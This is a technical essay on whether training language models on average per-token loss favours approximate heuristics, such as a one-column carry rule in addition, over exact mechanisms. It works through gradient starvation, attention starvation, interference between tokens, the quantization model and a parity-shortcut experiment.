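# Does training on average per-token loss favour approximately correct mechanisms over better ones?

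## How language models are trained, and what counts as an approximately correct mechanism

A language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece, or token. Developers train it on a very large amount of text, adjusting it to give higher probabilities to the tokens that actually came next. This reduces the loss, which is an average over all the tokens. A rule that is right nearly all the time can achieve most of the possible reduction, so training may favour approximately correct rules over better ones. This could mean only that training finds the approximate rule earlier, or it could mean that the approximate rule, once learned, slows or prevents the learning of a better one.

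For example, a model adding 147 + 255 writes the answer from left to right, so it has to produce the hundreds digit before the tens or the units. That digit is 1 + 2, plus 1 if the tens column carries. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, found that two small open models, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, behave as if they estimated the carry from the tens column alone. This works for 147 + 293, because 4 + 9 is 13 and there is a carry whatever the units are. It isn't enough for 147 + 255, where 4 + 5 is 9 and the carry depends on the units, so the rule amounts to a random guess between 3 and 4.

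Ten of the hundred possible pairs of digits add up to 9, so on random sums this rule gets the hundreds digit right about 95% of the time. Baeumel and colleagues predict 97.4% because they treat all nineteen possible column sums as equally common, but 9 is the most common. The two models, each tested with and without a worked example in the prompt, got that digit right between 94.6% and 98.0% of the time. In three of the four tests, they did slightly better than the rule alone would.

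### Tokens, loss and gradient

The pieces of text are called tokens, and they are usually chunks of words. In *AI and humanity's long conversation*, Williamson (2026) splits "I've never tickled an echidna!" into ten tokens, three of which make up "echidna". Among open models, Mistral and Gemma give each digit of a number its own token, while Llama-3 puts up to three digits in one token.

Write $p_\theta(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})$ for the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives to token $t_i$ after the tokens before it. The per-token loss on a text of $n$ tokens is

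$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_\theta(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})$$

and training averages this again over many texts. With natural logarithms, a token that got probability 1 costs nothing, one that got 0.5 costs 0.69, and one that got 0.1 costs 2.30. The expected value of this loss is the cross-entropy between the text and the model's predictions. It cannot fall below the entropy of the text itself, which for ordinary writing is well above zero, since nobody can fully predict the next word. Many papers report perplexity instead, which is $e$ raised to the power of the loss.

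In training, the model predicts each token from the true preceding tokens, not its own guesses. This is called teacher forcing. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) stress that this differs from use, when the model takes its own output as input. Under teacher forcing, a wrong hundreds digit affects only one term of the summed loss, because the model then predicts the tens digit from the correct hundreds digit.

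The parameters start out random. For each batch of text, the training program computes the gradient, the direction and size of the parameter change that would lower the loss fastest, takes a small step that way, and repeats. Since the loss is an average, so is the gradient, and tokens that the model already predicts with near certainty add almost nothing to it. (When one feature already predicts most examples and the training signal for another grows weak as a result, researchers speak of gradient starvation.)

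Suppose a model follows the carry rule perfectly on three-digit sums with three-digit answers, and splits its probability evenly between the two possible hundreds digits whenever the tens column adds up to 9. Its loss on the hundreds digit is then 0.69 in a tenth of cases and zero in the rest, or 0.069 on average. Its loss on the tens and units digits is zero, because the rule covers every column that affects them. The average loss over the three digits is therefore 0.023, compared with 2.303 for a model that spreads its probability evenly over the ten digits. The approximate rule removes 99% of that loss, so a fully correct method can remove only the remaining 1%.

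Most language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each token position and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads move information between positions. Each head computes weights over the current and earlier positions and brings in a weighted mix of information from them. A small network then transforms each vector separately. The number of layers limits how many of these operations the model can perform in sequence before producing the next token.

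Induction heads are a kind of attention head that turns up repeatedly. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. For example, once "echidna" has appeared in a text, the head can predict the word's second token from its first. Induction heads form abruptly early in training, as *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) recounts.

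A model can also write out intermediate steps before answering, in a chain of thought, with each step becoming input for the next. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) asked models to look up numbers in a list and keep a running sum. Without a chain of thought, DeepSeek-V3 failed at even four steps in a single reply, while R1, its reasoning version, managed over 100. A chain of thought can also start adding from the units digit, so that the model doesn't have to guess any carries.

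### Heuristics, shortcuts and exact mechanisms

A mechanism is the computation inside a network that produces its answers on some kind of input. A heuristic is a mechanism that gives the right answer on most training inputs and the wrong answer on the rest, which form an identifiable group. An exact mechanism gives the right answer on every valid input of the task, up to a stated size. The size must be stated because a method that checks both columns to the right of the hundreds, for example, is exact for three-digit sums but can fail on four-digit ones.

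A shortcut is a heuristic that relies on a feature correlated with the answer in training but not part of the task's rule. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues describe image classifiers that recognise cows by the grass around them and fail on cows at the beach. The carry rule is not a shortcut in this sense, because the neighbouring column it uses is part of the rule of addition, but it ignores the columns further along. Geirhos and colleagues also raise the general worry that a function only needs to be approximately correct on the inputs that account for most of the probability to get a high average score.

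A heuristic's accuracy depends on both the rule and the data. When adding two numbers, one of the 19 possible column sums leaves the carry undetermined. When adding four, Baeumel and colleagues count nine such sums out of 37.

In the limiting case, the heuristic never fails on the training data. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) studied such a case in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* They trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets as valid or invalid, using only strings on which two rules agreed. One rule is that a valid string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and the other is that its brackets are properly nested. All the networks reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the same kind. On strings like "))((", which balance in number but do not nest, the networks fell into groups, some following the counting rule and others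 the nesting rule. The loss did not favour either rule, and which one a network followed depended on the number of layers, the random starting point and other settings. Averaging becomes relevant when the training data do contain inputs on which the heuristic fails, but only a few.

### Three meanings of "better"

A mechanism can be better because it has a lower loss on the training distribution, because it is correct on rare inputs, or because it is correct on inputs longer than any in training. Even in addition, a mechanism can be better in one of these ways but not another. The table compares three mechanisms, assuming each answers with its most probable digit.

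| Mechanism | Loss per digit, three-digit sums | Hundreds digit of 147 + 255 | Thousands digit of 1447 + 2553 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses one column to the right | 0.023 | coin toss | coin toss |
| Uses two columns to the right | 0 | right | coin toss |
| Uses all columns, gives the right digit a probability of only 0.95 | 0.051 | right | right |

The mechanism that is right everywhere has the highest loss of the three. Gradient descent would push it to make its predictions more confident, which would lower its loss. But a half-learned mechanism may well have this little confidence in its correct predictions, and while it does, average loss favours the one-column rule.

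Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, trained a transformer to decide whether strings of up to 16 bits hold an odd number of ones, and saved it every hundred steps. On new strings of the training lengths, the saved versions with higher accuracy tended to have lower loss, with a correlation of −0.94. On strings of 128 bits the correlation was positive, and the most accurate saved version had one of the worst losses. This happened because loss depends on the model's confidence as well as its accuracy. On a yes-or-no task, a model that is right 90% of the time, always with 90% confidence, has a loss of 0.325. A model that is right 95% of the time, always with 99.9% confidence, has a higher loss of 0.346, because each confident error adds so much to the loss.

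### Token accuracy and whole answers

Token accuracy is the share of individual tokens that are correct, and exact-match accuracy is the share of answers in which every token is correct. If a model answers 147 + 255 with 302 instead of 402, two of the three digits are correct but the answer is wrong. Exact-match accuracy quickly falls below token accuracy as answers get longer. If each token has probability $\varepsilon$ of being wrong when the tokens before it are correct, an answer of $L$ tokens is fully correct with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^L$. At 99% accuracy per token, the probability that a 100-token answer is fully correct is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%.

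The same figure follows from the loss, because the summed loss on an answer is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the whole answer. A hundred tokens at 0.01005 each add up to 1.005, and $e^{-1.005}$ is 0.37. The per-token loss therefore does reflect accuracy on whole answers, but a tiny difference in the average can be decisive. Lowering the average loss from 0.010 to 0.005 raises exact-match accuracy on hundred-token answers from 37% to 61%, while the same reduction from 2.300 to 2.295 has no noticeable effect.

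Veličković and colleagues proved an extreme version of this for a wide class of transformers. If such a model correctly and confidently copies longer and longer stretches of some bit string, then for every long enough stretch there is another string, differing by one bit, that the model copies wrongly. The model's average losses on the two strings get closer as the length grows.

A reported accuracy of 99% is an average over positions and answers, and treating errors as independent and equally likely everywhere is an assumption. The same average is possible when 99% of answers are fully right, because all the errors are in one answer out of a hundred, and when no answer is fully right, because each contains one error.

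Real errors cluster. In *AI-rithmetic* (2026), Bie, Dick and colleagues gave models including Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 sums of up to 100 digits. Many errors fell next to columns that add up to 9 or 10, which are just below or at the threshold for a carry and make up about a fifth of all columns. Among those columns, the errors looked roughly independent, most clearly for Gemma 3 27B. So for a 100-digit sum, the exponent for this kind of error is closer to 20 than to 100. *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers* (2023) reports results consistent with this. Wrong answers to 20-digit sums usually had only a few wrong digits, and nearly all came from sums with at least two carries in a row.

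In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) extend the idea to text in general by assuming a high error rate for a few key tokens and a very low one for the rest. They argue from other groups' results and fit no data of their own, so their formula is best read as a proposal. Sinha and colleagues found a departure in the other direction, where one mistake makes the next more likely. When they planted errors in the record of a model's earlier replies, its later steps got worse. Models that used chain-of-thought reasoning did not show this effect.

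### Three claims to keep apart

The weakest claim is that models learn approximate rules *first*. It predicts that, for part of training, the model follows the heuristic on inputs where the heuristic and the better rule disagree, then switches. If accuracy on those inputs rises along with everything else, the claim fails for that task. The overall loss curve cannot settle this. Biderman and colleagues point out that a smooth average can hide sudden gains in single skills, which show up only when researchers split the loss by type of example. Li and colleagues did see some of their one-layer networks make this switch. On strings where the two rules disagree, the networks first judged by the first bracket alone, a rule that is right on three quarters of the training data, and later settled on counting.

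An approximate rule may come first just because it is simple, without delaying a better one. To show a delay, we need to compare two training runs that differ only in whether the approximate rule is available. If the model learns the better rule sooner when the approximate one is unavailable, the approximate rule delayed it. If the model learns it at the same time or later, the approximate rule was harmless or even helped. Clean comparisons are hard to make, because the obvious way to disable an approximate rule is to add examples on which it fails, and those examples also teach the better rule directly.

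The strongest claim is that approximate rules *block* better ones. This holds only if the exact mechanism remains absent long after the network has learned the heuristic, and the same network can learn the exact mechanism from other data or with another objective. Otherwise the network may simply be too small. For example, none of Li and colleagues' one-layer networks learned the nesting rule, but some with two or three layers did, which suggests that the one-layer networks failed because of their depth rather than because of a rival rule. It is also evidence against blocking if the network learns the better mechanism with more training, or still fails to learn it once the heuristic is gone. A finite training run can't show that a network would never learn the better mechanism, so any finding of blocking applies only to a given amount of training.

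### How researchers identify a mechanism

The simplest way to find out which mechanism a network uses is to test it on inputs where two candidate rules give different answers. Baeumel and colleagues wrote five sets of 100 addition problems, grouped by where carries arise. The models did well on the three sets in which the tens digits alone determine whether to carry into the hundreds, and badly on the two in which those digits add up to 9.

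In probing, researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict some quantity from a network's internal activations. While Mistral and Gemma were producing the hundreds digit, probes could recover the units digit less than 24% of the time, against 10% for guessing, which suggests that the models were making little use of the units. However, probes show only what information is present, and a network can hold information that plays no part in its answer. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn against concluding too much from the presence of information.

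Researchers intervene on a model to find out what plays a part in its output. In ablation, they remove a component and see what changes. In activation patching, they overwrite some activations with ones saved from a run on another input (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). For example, they could run a model on 147 + 251, which needs no carry, copy one component's activations into a run on 147 + 255, and see whether the first digit of the answer drops from 4 to 3.

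Neither method is fully reliable. Zhang and Nanda (2023) found in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* that their results varied with how they altered the input and scored the output. Li and colleagues found attention heads whose presence predicted the nesting rule, but removing some of them showed that those heads had been working against it. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports that several circuits and several algorithms fitted the same behaviour in networks small enough to list every candidate explanation.

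Test inputs on which two stated rules disagree will often show which rule a network follows, and this is easier than identifying one circuit among all possible ones. The safest test inputs are rare ones from within the training distribution, because what a network does on unfamiliar inputs can be left over from early training. At the end of training, a few of Li and colleagues' networks still judged unfamiliar strings by their first bracket. They cannot have judged familiar strings this way, or they would not have reached 99% accuracy.

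## How much gradient is left once a heuristic works

The one-column carry rule removes 99% of the loss on three-digit sums, but that figure doesn't measure how hard the last 1% is to learn. Training follows the gradient, which can still be large enough for learning to continue when little loss remains. We can calculate the gradient exactly for a choice between two answers.

### The gradient for a choice between two answers

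Suppose the next token is either A or B. The model computes a score $z$, called a logit, and gives A the probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Write $y = 1$ if the token turns out to be A and $y = 0$ if it is B. The loss on the token is

$$\ell = -y\log p - (1-y)\log(1-p)$$

and since $dp/dz = p(1-p)$, its derivative simplifies to

$$\frac{d\ell}{dz} = p - y.$$

The gradient on the score therefore has size $q$, the probability the model gave to the wrong answer. A token the model gets right with 99% confidence contributes 0.01, and one it gets wrong with 99% confidence contributes 0.99.

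Suppose the score is a weighted sum of features. Each feature is +1 when it points to A, −1 when it points to B and 0 when it has no bearing on the token. By the chain rule, each token pushes a feature's weight up by $q$ if the feature points to the right answer and down by $q$ if it points to the wrong one. The average push is the negative gradient of the average loss with respect to that weight.

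Suppose a model has three such features. The heuristic points to the right answer on 95% of tokens and to the wrong one on 5%. The exact feature points to the right answer on every token. The exceptions feature points to the right answer on the 5% that the heuristic gets wrong and is 0 everywhere else. In the table below, only the heuristic has any weight yet, and the columns differ in how much probability the model gives to the heuristic's answer.

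| | 50% (before training) | 95% | 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push on the heuristic's weight | 0.45 | 0 | −0.049 |
| Push on the exact feature's weight | 0.5 | 0.095 | 0.051 |
| Push on the exceptions feature's weight | 0.025 | 0.0475 | 0.050 |
| Average loss, in nats | 0.693 | 0.199 | 0.346 |

At 95%, the model's confidence matches the heuristic's accuracy. Each token on which the heuristic works pushes its weight up by 0.05, and each exception pushes it down by 0.95. These pushes cancel because the heuristic works on 19 tokens for every exception. The push on the exact feature has fallen from 0.5 to 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095. Half of this comes from the exceptions and half from the ordinary tokens, where the model still gives the right answer a probability of only 95%. The push on the exceptions feature has nearly doubled, because the model now gives the right answer on those tokens a probability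 of 5% instead of 50%. A working heuristic therefore weakens the training signal for a mechanism that would replace it, while strengthening the signal for one that corrects its exceptions.

The first column also bears on the claim that approximate rules are learned first. Before training, the exact feature gets a slightly larger gradient than the heuristic, so it would grow faster if both were available at equal strength. Since the loss doesn't favour the heuristic at the start, a heuristic that gets ahead in a real network must do so because the network can compute it more easily or already computes it.

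In this small model, the heuristic delays the learning of the exact feature. With a learning rate of 1 and only these two features present, the exact feature's weight takes about 39 steps to overtake the heuristic's weight and get the exceptions right. Without the heuristic, it would grow to the same size in about 10. It does eventually overtake because the loss here is convex, so there is no local minimum or plateau where gradient descent could get stuck. In a deep network, the loss is not convex, and layers have to build the exact feature out of parts that may be useless on their own. A finished mechanism would get the push of 0.095, but a half-built one may get much less.

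### Rare tokens and overconfident heuristics

At 95% confidence, a perfect mechanism could still reduce the loss by 0.199 nats on each token that poses this kind of choice, which is substantial. If only one token in a thousand does, the possible reduction averages 0.0002 nats per token of text, and the average gradient on the exact feature is 0.000095. Small language models have losses of around 3 nats, so the improvement would be invisible in a loss curve. In a batch of half a million tokens, 500 would pose the choice and 25 of those would be exceptions.

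An overconfident heuristic has a higher loss, averaging 0.346 nats at 99.9% confidence. Most of the new pressure falls on the heuristic's own weight, which now gets a push of −0.049, rather than favouring a better mechanism. Lowering that one weight from 6.9 to 2.9 brings the confidence back to 95% and removes 43% of the loss, but the model still makes exactly the same errors. The push on the exact feature is smaller at 99.9% than at 95% because the ordinary tokens have stopped contributing.

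Hedging works even better if the model can tell which inputs are risky. With the one-column carry rule, which is also right about 95% of the time, only sums whose tens column adds up to 9 are risky. A model that hedges only on those sums has a loss of 0.069 on the hundreds digit, about a third of the 0.199 it would have if it hedged equally on every sum. It still lacks a feature that reads the units column in those cases. The gradient towards learning that feature is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, the same as when the model was guessing every carry, even though the rule has removed most of the loss.

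### Gradient starvation

Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018) introduced the term gradient starvation in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*. They studied a two-class classifier with one hidden layer, under strong assumptions. Inputs of the same class must point in broadly similar directions and inputs of different classes must not, so a straight line or plane can separate the classes. Each hidden neuron must also respond to only one class at the start of training, and its output weight must have the right sign.

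Suppose that every example of the first class contains a feature $x_1$, that a fraction $\lambda$ of them also contain a second feature $x_2$, and that neither occurs in the other class. Either feature alone would then identify the class with certainty. Training stops once the network gives every example of the first class a probability of at least $1-\delta$. Tachet des Combes and colleagues proved that an input with only $x_2$ then gets a probability of at most

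$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\right)^{\lambda}}.$$

With $\lambda = 0.1$ and a required confidence of 99.99%, the limit is 72%. A feature present in a tenth of the examples would get fewer updates even without starvation. Starvation adds to this disadvantage because every example with $x_2$ also contains $x_1$. As the network learns $x_1$, its error on those examples shrinks, leaving less error for $x_2$ to reduce.

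The bound approaches 100% as $\delta$ goes to zero, so in principle longer training solves the problem. But for the bound to reach even 99% with $\lambda = 0.1$, the network's probability for the correct answer on ordinary examples would have to be within about $10^{-20}$ of 1. Its logit grows more slowly than the logarithm of training time, so no real training run would get there. In an experiment, the delay that the theory predicts would therefore look like blocking.

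They also tried it on photographs of cats and dogs, making the dogs brighter and the cats darker. A standard network classified every modified test image correctly but only 43.2% of the unmodified ones, which is worse than guessing. The animals' shapes were still in the training images, but brightness was already enough to predict every label.

Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, gave a more general account of how two features interact. It assumes two classes and a network so wide that its output is nearly a linear function of its parameters (the neural tangent kernel regime). A feature here is a direction in the matrix of the network's initial gradients, and its strength is the corresponding singular value. One feature starves another if making the first stronger lowers the network's final response to the second. They proved that the stronger feature starves the weaker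 one when the two are slightly coupled, meaning that examples share them. The result is about the end point of training with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, so training longer would not help. It shows that the response to the weaker feature is lower, but not that it is zero.

"Gradient Starvation: A Learning Proclivity in Neural Networks" gives an example with two classes of points arranged in interlocking curves on a plane. In one version, no straight line separates the classes, and a network with 500 hidden units learns a curved boundary that uses both coordinates. In the other, the points are shifted slightly to open a gap of 0.1 between the classes. The network then separates them using only the horizontal coordinate, although the curved boundary would still leave a wider margin. Longer training, other optimisers, other architectures and the usual forms of regularisation did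 not restore the curved boundary, but penalising large logits did. This penalty, called spectral decoupling, keeps the network from becoming so confident that the remaining feature gets no gradient.

Their test on photographs of celebrities is closer to the case of rare exceptions. The task was to tell blond hair from dark, and blond men made up 0.85% of the training images. Ordinary training reached 94.6% accuracy on average and 40.4% on the worst group. With a version of the logit penalty tuned separately for each class, the average fell to 91.6% and the worst group rose to 83.2%. The same kind of network could do much better on that group, so the low accuracy under ordinary training was not due to a lack of capacity.

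Much of this does not carry over to language models. In the proof by Tachet des Combes and colleagues and in the two-curve example, the first feature explains every training example. In text, some loss always remains, and a heuristic that fails on 5% of tokens leaves large errors on those tokens. The tangent-kernel theory also cannot describe a transformer that builds a new mechanism out of several layers, because a network in that regime keeps the features it started with. Finally, most language models train with Adam, an optimiser that divides each parameter's gradient by that gradient's recent typical size, so a small but steady gradient can still produce a large step. The gradient's size therefore matters less than whether gradients from other tokens outweigh it.

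### Starvation inside attention

In *Syntax vs. Semantics*, Zhao and Du (2026) looked for a form of starvation specific to transformers. An attention head gives each position a score and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. The gradient on a position's score is proportional to the weight the position already has. If one position scores $g$ higher than another and takes nearly all the attention, the second has a weight of about $e^{-g}$. When $g$ is 5, that weight is about 0.7%, so less than a hundredth of the error signal reaches the second score.

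This could make the delay much longer than in the 95% example, where the exceptions kept producing a strong gradient because the model was badly wrong on them. In this case, the head can learn almost nothing about where it should have attended, even when the model is badly wrong.

To test the idea, Zhao and Du trained a small transformer on synthetic code with variable assignments and sums. Early on, its attention was fixed on syntax tokens such as "=" and ";", and it used the variables badly. When attention moved to the variables, accuracy rose quickly. Masking the gradients from syntax tokens, or removing those tokens from the code, made the model learn the variables sooner than in the control run. Adding noise to the gradients from variable tokens made it learn them later.

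That is good evidence of a delay, because the runs differ in a single intervention and the control run learns the variables too. It isn't quite evidence about heuristics, because the model predicts syntax tokens and variables at different positions. The competition is therefore between two parts of the loss rather than between an approximate and a better mechanism for the same answer. Removing the markers also leaves the head with fewer positions to attend to, which could by itself make the task easier. In Pythia-160M, a small language model with public checkpoints, the gradient showed almost no alignment with the links between variables at first. The alignment spiked briefly around step 5,000 and rose steadily from step 20,000. This fits the account but doesn't show that syntax kept the alignment low.

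A language model's last layer can also weaken the gradient, whether or not the model has learned a heuristic. This layer turns a vector of perhaps a few thousand numbers into scores for a much larger vocabulary, and the error signal has to come back through it. In *Lost in Backpropagation*, Godey and Artzi (2026) measured that 95–99% of the gradient's norm is lost there, and found in controlled training runs that this made even trivial patterns unlearnable. So when a network fails to learn a better mechanism, a heuristic that leaves too little gradient is only one possible cause.

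### Opposed gradients in language models

If tokens pull a shared parameter in opposite directions, learning can slow down even though many tokens still have large errors. Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*. They trained models of 14 million to 472 million parameters on web text and found that the loss falls quickly at first, then abruptly starts to fall more slowly after about 5,000 steps. On logarithmic axes, the curve looks like two straight lines with a bend between them, which they call loss deceleration.

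To explain it, they recorded the loss on individual tokens at step $t$ and again at step $2t$. If $\Delta\ell_i$ is the change on token $i$, the destructive interference is

$$D = 1 - \frac{\left|\sum_i \Delta\ell_i\right|}{\sum_i \left|\Delta\ell_i\right|}.$$

If the loss on one token falls by 0.3 and the loss on another rises by 0.1, then $D = 1 - 0.2/0.4 = 0.5$. $D$ is 0 if the loss falls on every token, and 1 if the increases and decreases cancel completely. Mircea and colleagues call training with $D$ close to 1 zero-sum learning.

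During deceleration, $D$ rose from about 0.5 to 0.95. Only the fraction $1-D$ of the changes contributes to overall progress, so this rise made progress ten times slower. The average size of the changes fell from 0.75 to 0.5 over the same period, which slowed progress by a further factor of only 1.5. The model's predictions were still changing a good deal, but losses on some tokens cancelled nearly all the gains on others.

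They applied the same formula to the gradients, one parameter at a time. Computing a separate gradient for every token takes a great deal of compute, so they used a proxy that needs less and checked it against the true gradients in models of up to 144 million parameters. The proxy followed the same pattern but underestimated how strongly the gradients opposed each other. The gradients were already strongly opposed at the start of training and almost completely opposed by the bend.

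Some opposition between token gradients is bound to appear whenever training slows down, because near any stationary point the average gradient is close to zero while the gradients of single tokens are not. In the 95% example, the gradients from ordinary tokens and exceptions cancel exactly on the heuristic's weight, so $D$ is 1. On the exact feature's weight, all tokens push in the same direction, so $D$ is 0. Progress resumes once the model has a feature that distinguishes the two groups of tokens. Mircea and colleagues did not look for heuristics behind the opposition they measured, so it is a conjecture that opposition arises this way in language models.

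*LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* (2026) gives the conjecture some indirect support. It compares models trained on language with randomly initialised ones as they learn to predict time series. In the language-trained models, the gradients from 32 different series were well aligned from the first step, and the loss fell immediately. In the randomly initialised models, alignment stayed near zero until between steps 64 and 256, and the loss began to fall only then. How much examples conflict therefore depends on the features a network already has.

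Larger models had a lower loss at the bend, 3.16 for the largest against 4.05 for the smallest. Most of that advantage was already there by step 32, because their gradients were larger at the very start. Larger models also improved faster afterwards. Doubling the number of steps after the bend lowered the loss by about 0.9% for the 14-million-parameter model and about 2.4% for the 472-million-parameter model.

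The faster improvement coincided with less interference between tokens. Averaged over all parameters, the gradients from different tokens were more opposed in larger models, but these models also had more parameters on which the gradients agreed. Mircea and colleagues suggest that these parameters give a larger model more directions in which many tokens can improve together. They could not measure interference in the 1- and 7-billion-parameter models they used for comparison, because those models had too few early checkpoints, so the finding rests on models that are very small by current standards.

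### When a better mechanism pays for its complexity

One can also compare finished mechanisms, rather than single gradient steps, and ask when an efficient learner should switch from a simple mechanism to a more complex one with lower loss. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) does this for small transformers on three kinds of task. In one, the model receives a series of draws from an urn holding several types of ball and predicts the next draw. Training uses a fixed set of $D$ urns. A memorising predictor stores the mix of balls in each of these urns and infers which urn the draws came from. A generalising predictor estimates the mix from the draws so far.

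The memorising predictor has the lower training loss but is more complex because it has to store every urn. Measured by training loss, the generalising predictor is therefore the approximate rule, although it does better on new urns. With intermediate numbers of urns, the transformers first behaved like the generalising predictor and later like the memorising one.

Wurgaft and colleagues explain this with a formula for the log-odds in favour of the memorising predictor after $N$ training steps:

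$$\eta = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L - \Delta K^{\beta}$$

Here $\Delta L$ is the average loss that the memorising predictor saves, and $\Delta K^{\beta}$ is the penalty for its extra complexity. They estimated complexity by compressing the code and data that each predictor needs. The switch comes when $\eta$ passes zero. Only $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are fitted, and the formula predicted the transformers' behaviour very closely, including in runs not used for the fit. The correlation between the predicted odds and the measured similarity to each predictor was at least 0.98 in all three tasks.

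With enough training, the formula always favours the mechanism with the lower loss, however complex it is. The number of steps before the switch is proportional to $(1/\Delta L)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$, so it can be very large when the loss advantage $\Delta L$ is small. If a better mechanism matters on only one token in a thousand, its average saving is a thousand times smaller than if it mattered on every token, and the switch takes more than a thousand times as many steps, or a million times as many with $\alpha = 0.5$. Wider networks switch sooner, because the fitted complexity penalty shrinks as width grows.

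A rough calculation shows where this account may fall short. Without the discount from $\alpha$, the earlier saving of 0.0002 nats per token adds up to about 200,000 nats, or 36 kilobytes, over a billion tokens. A computer program that adds numbers exactly takes up far less than that. If a network still uses a heuristic for addition after many billions of tokens, the length of the program can hardly be the reason. The exact method may be hard to carry out in a fixed number of layers, or gradient descent may have no easy route to it. Wurgaft and colleagues regard the simple link they assume between program length and complexity for a transformer as a crucial limitation. And since their formula compares finished predictors, it cannot represent a network that gets stuck on the way from one to another.

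### Skills in order of frequency

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) suppose that a language model learns separate units, or quanta, each of which it either has or lacks. A unit might be a fact, or a skill such as continuing a numbered list. Networks first learn the units that are useful most often. The $k$-th unit helps on a share of tokens proportional to $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$, a power law whose $\alpha$ is unrelated to the one above.

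If the number of steps needed to learn a unit is inversely proportional to how often it helps, exceptions are learned late because they are rare. Suppose a heuristic applies to one token in a thousand and 5% of those are exceptions. A correction for the exceptions helps on one token in 20,000, so it takes 20 times as many steps to learn as the heuristic. This would happen even if the two didn't compete, so a late correction is poor evidence that the heuristic delayed it.

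Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on artificial data with 500 tasks. Each task was to say whether three particular bits in a string of 100 contained an odd number of ones, and some tasks came up far more often than others. Small networks learned the tasks roughly in order of frequency. The loss on each task stayed flat for a while and then dropped suddenly, but the average loss over all tasks fell smoothly.

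Michaud and colleagues' model predicts that more training lets a network learn rarer skills and that more parameters let it hold more of them, but the effect on average loss is slight. They measured a scaling exponent of 0.083 across the Pythia models, which means that doubling the parameters doubles the number of skills but lowers the reducible part of the loss by less than 6%. Doubling the training steps has about the same effect. In this model, a larger network can learn more skills but does not learn any of them sooner. In Wurgaft and colleagues' account, by contrast, a wider network switches to the more complex mechanism earlier. Michaud and colleagues concede that larger networks learn more efficiently in practice than their model predicts.

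The timing is also open to doubt. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) points out that the quantization model usually underestimates how fast loss falls with training steps. It proposes the Domino model, in which loss falls equally fast with steps and with parameters, and finds that this fits published results better.

*Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test so far on real text, with more than 110 training runs and models of up to 6 billion parameters. It tracks the loss on individual tokens in context. The loss on a token typically stayed flat, dropped within a short stretch of training, and then levelled off again. The drop for a given token came at about the same time in runs with different random seeds, so the timing depends mostly on the text rather than on chance. Many of these drops came early and progressively fewer came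 later, roughly following a power law, and this distribution of times was enough to reconstruct the shape of the overall loss curve.

The method finds a single drop per token partly because it fits one S-shaped curve to each token. Michaud and colleagues found that the loss on most individual tokens drops at several model sizes, as it would if several skills helped to predict them. The first drop could then come from a heuristic and a later one from something better, and a single fitted curve would pick out whichever was larger. Wang and colleagues still used the timing of the fitted drops to make validation loss fall 11% faster, by giving more weight in each stretch of training to texts whose tokens were due to be learned then.

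The frequency account also treats skills as independent, which Michaud and colleagues list among its weaknesses. They suggest that a network may have to learn some skills before others. If so, a heuristic could even help the network learn the better mechanism faster. For example, a method that looks two columns to the right for a carry still has to add up the first column, and a network that has learned the one-column rule can already do that.

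## Parity with a misleading shortcut

A shortcut may also help a network learn a better mechanism, as one seemed to in a July 2026 experiment. The researchers trained small transformers to read five integers between 0 and 19 and decide whether their sum is even or odd (its parity). The shortcut was the parity of the largest integer, which matched the parity of the sum in a fraction $r$ of the training examples.

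For example, the integers 3, 8, 14, 5 and 7 add up to 37, which is odd, but the largest of them is 14, which is even, so the shortcut gives the wrong answer. If the 7 were a 6, the largest integer would still be 14 but the sum would be 36, so the shortcut would give the right answer.

Parity is hard to learn gradually because a partly built rule is useless. With random integers, a network that correctly adds four of the five still has to guess whether the total is odd or even. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2025) proves that gradient-based training needs many iterations to learn parity without intermediate steps.

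### Which models learned the true rule

The transformers had one or two layers, with one or two attention heads in each. The researchers trained each configuration 30 times from different random starting points, for 15,000 epochs (passes through the training data). They tested the models on an adversarial set of new examples in which the shortcut was always wrong. A model that follows the shortcut scores 0% on this set, one that guesses scores about 50%, and one that adds up all five integers scores 100%. A run counted as a success if it reached 100% at any point in training. The table gives the number of successes out of 30.

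| Model | $r = 0.5$ | $r = 0.7$ | $r = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, one head | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| One layer, two heads | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Two layers, one head | 3 | 8 | 16 |
| Two layers, two heads | 0 | 13 | 23 |

The shortcut is wrong in half of the training examples at $r = 0.5$, so it carries no information, and in only a tenth of them at $r = 0.9$. The two-layer models therefore learned the true rule more often from data with fewer counterexamples to the shortcut, even though counterexamples provide direct training on that rule.

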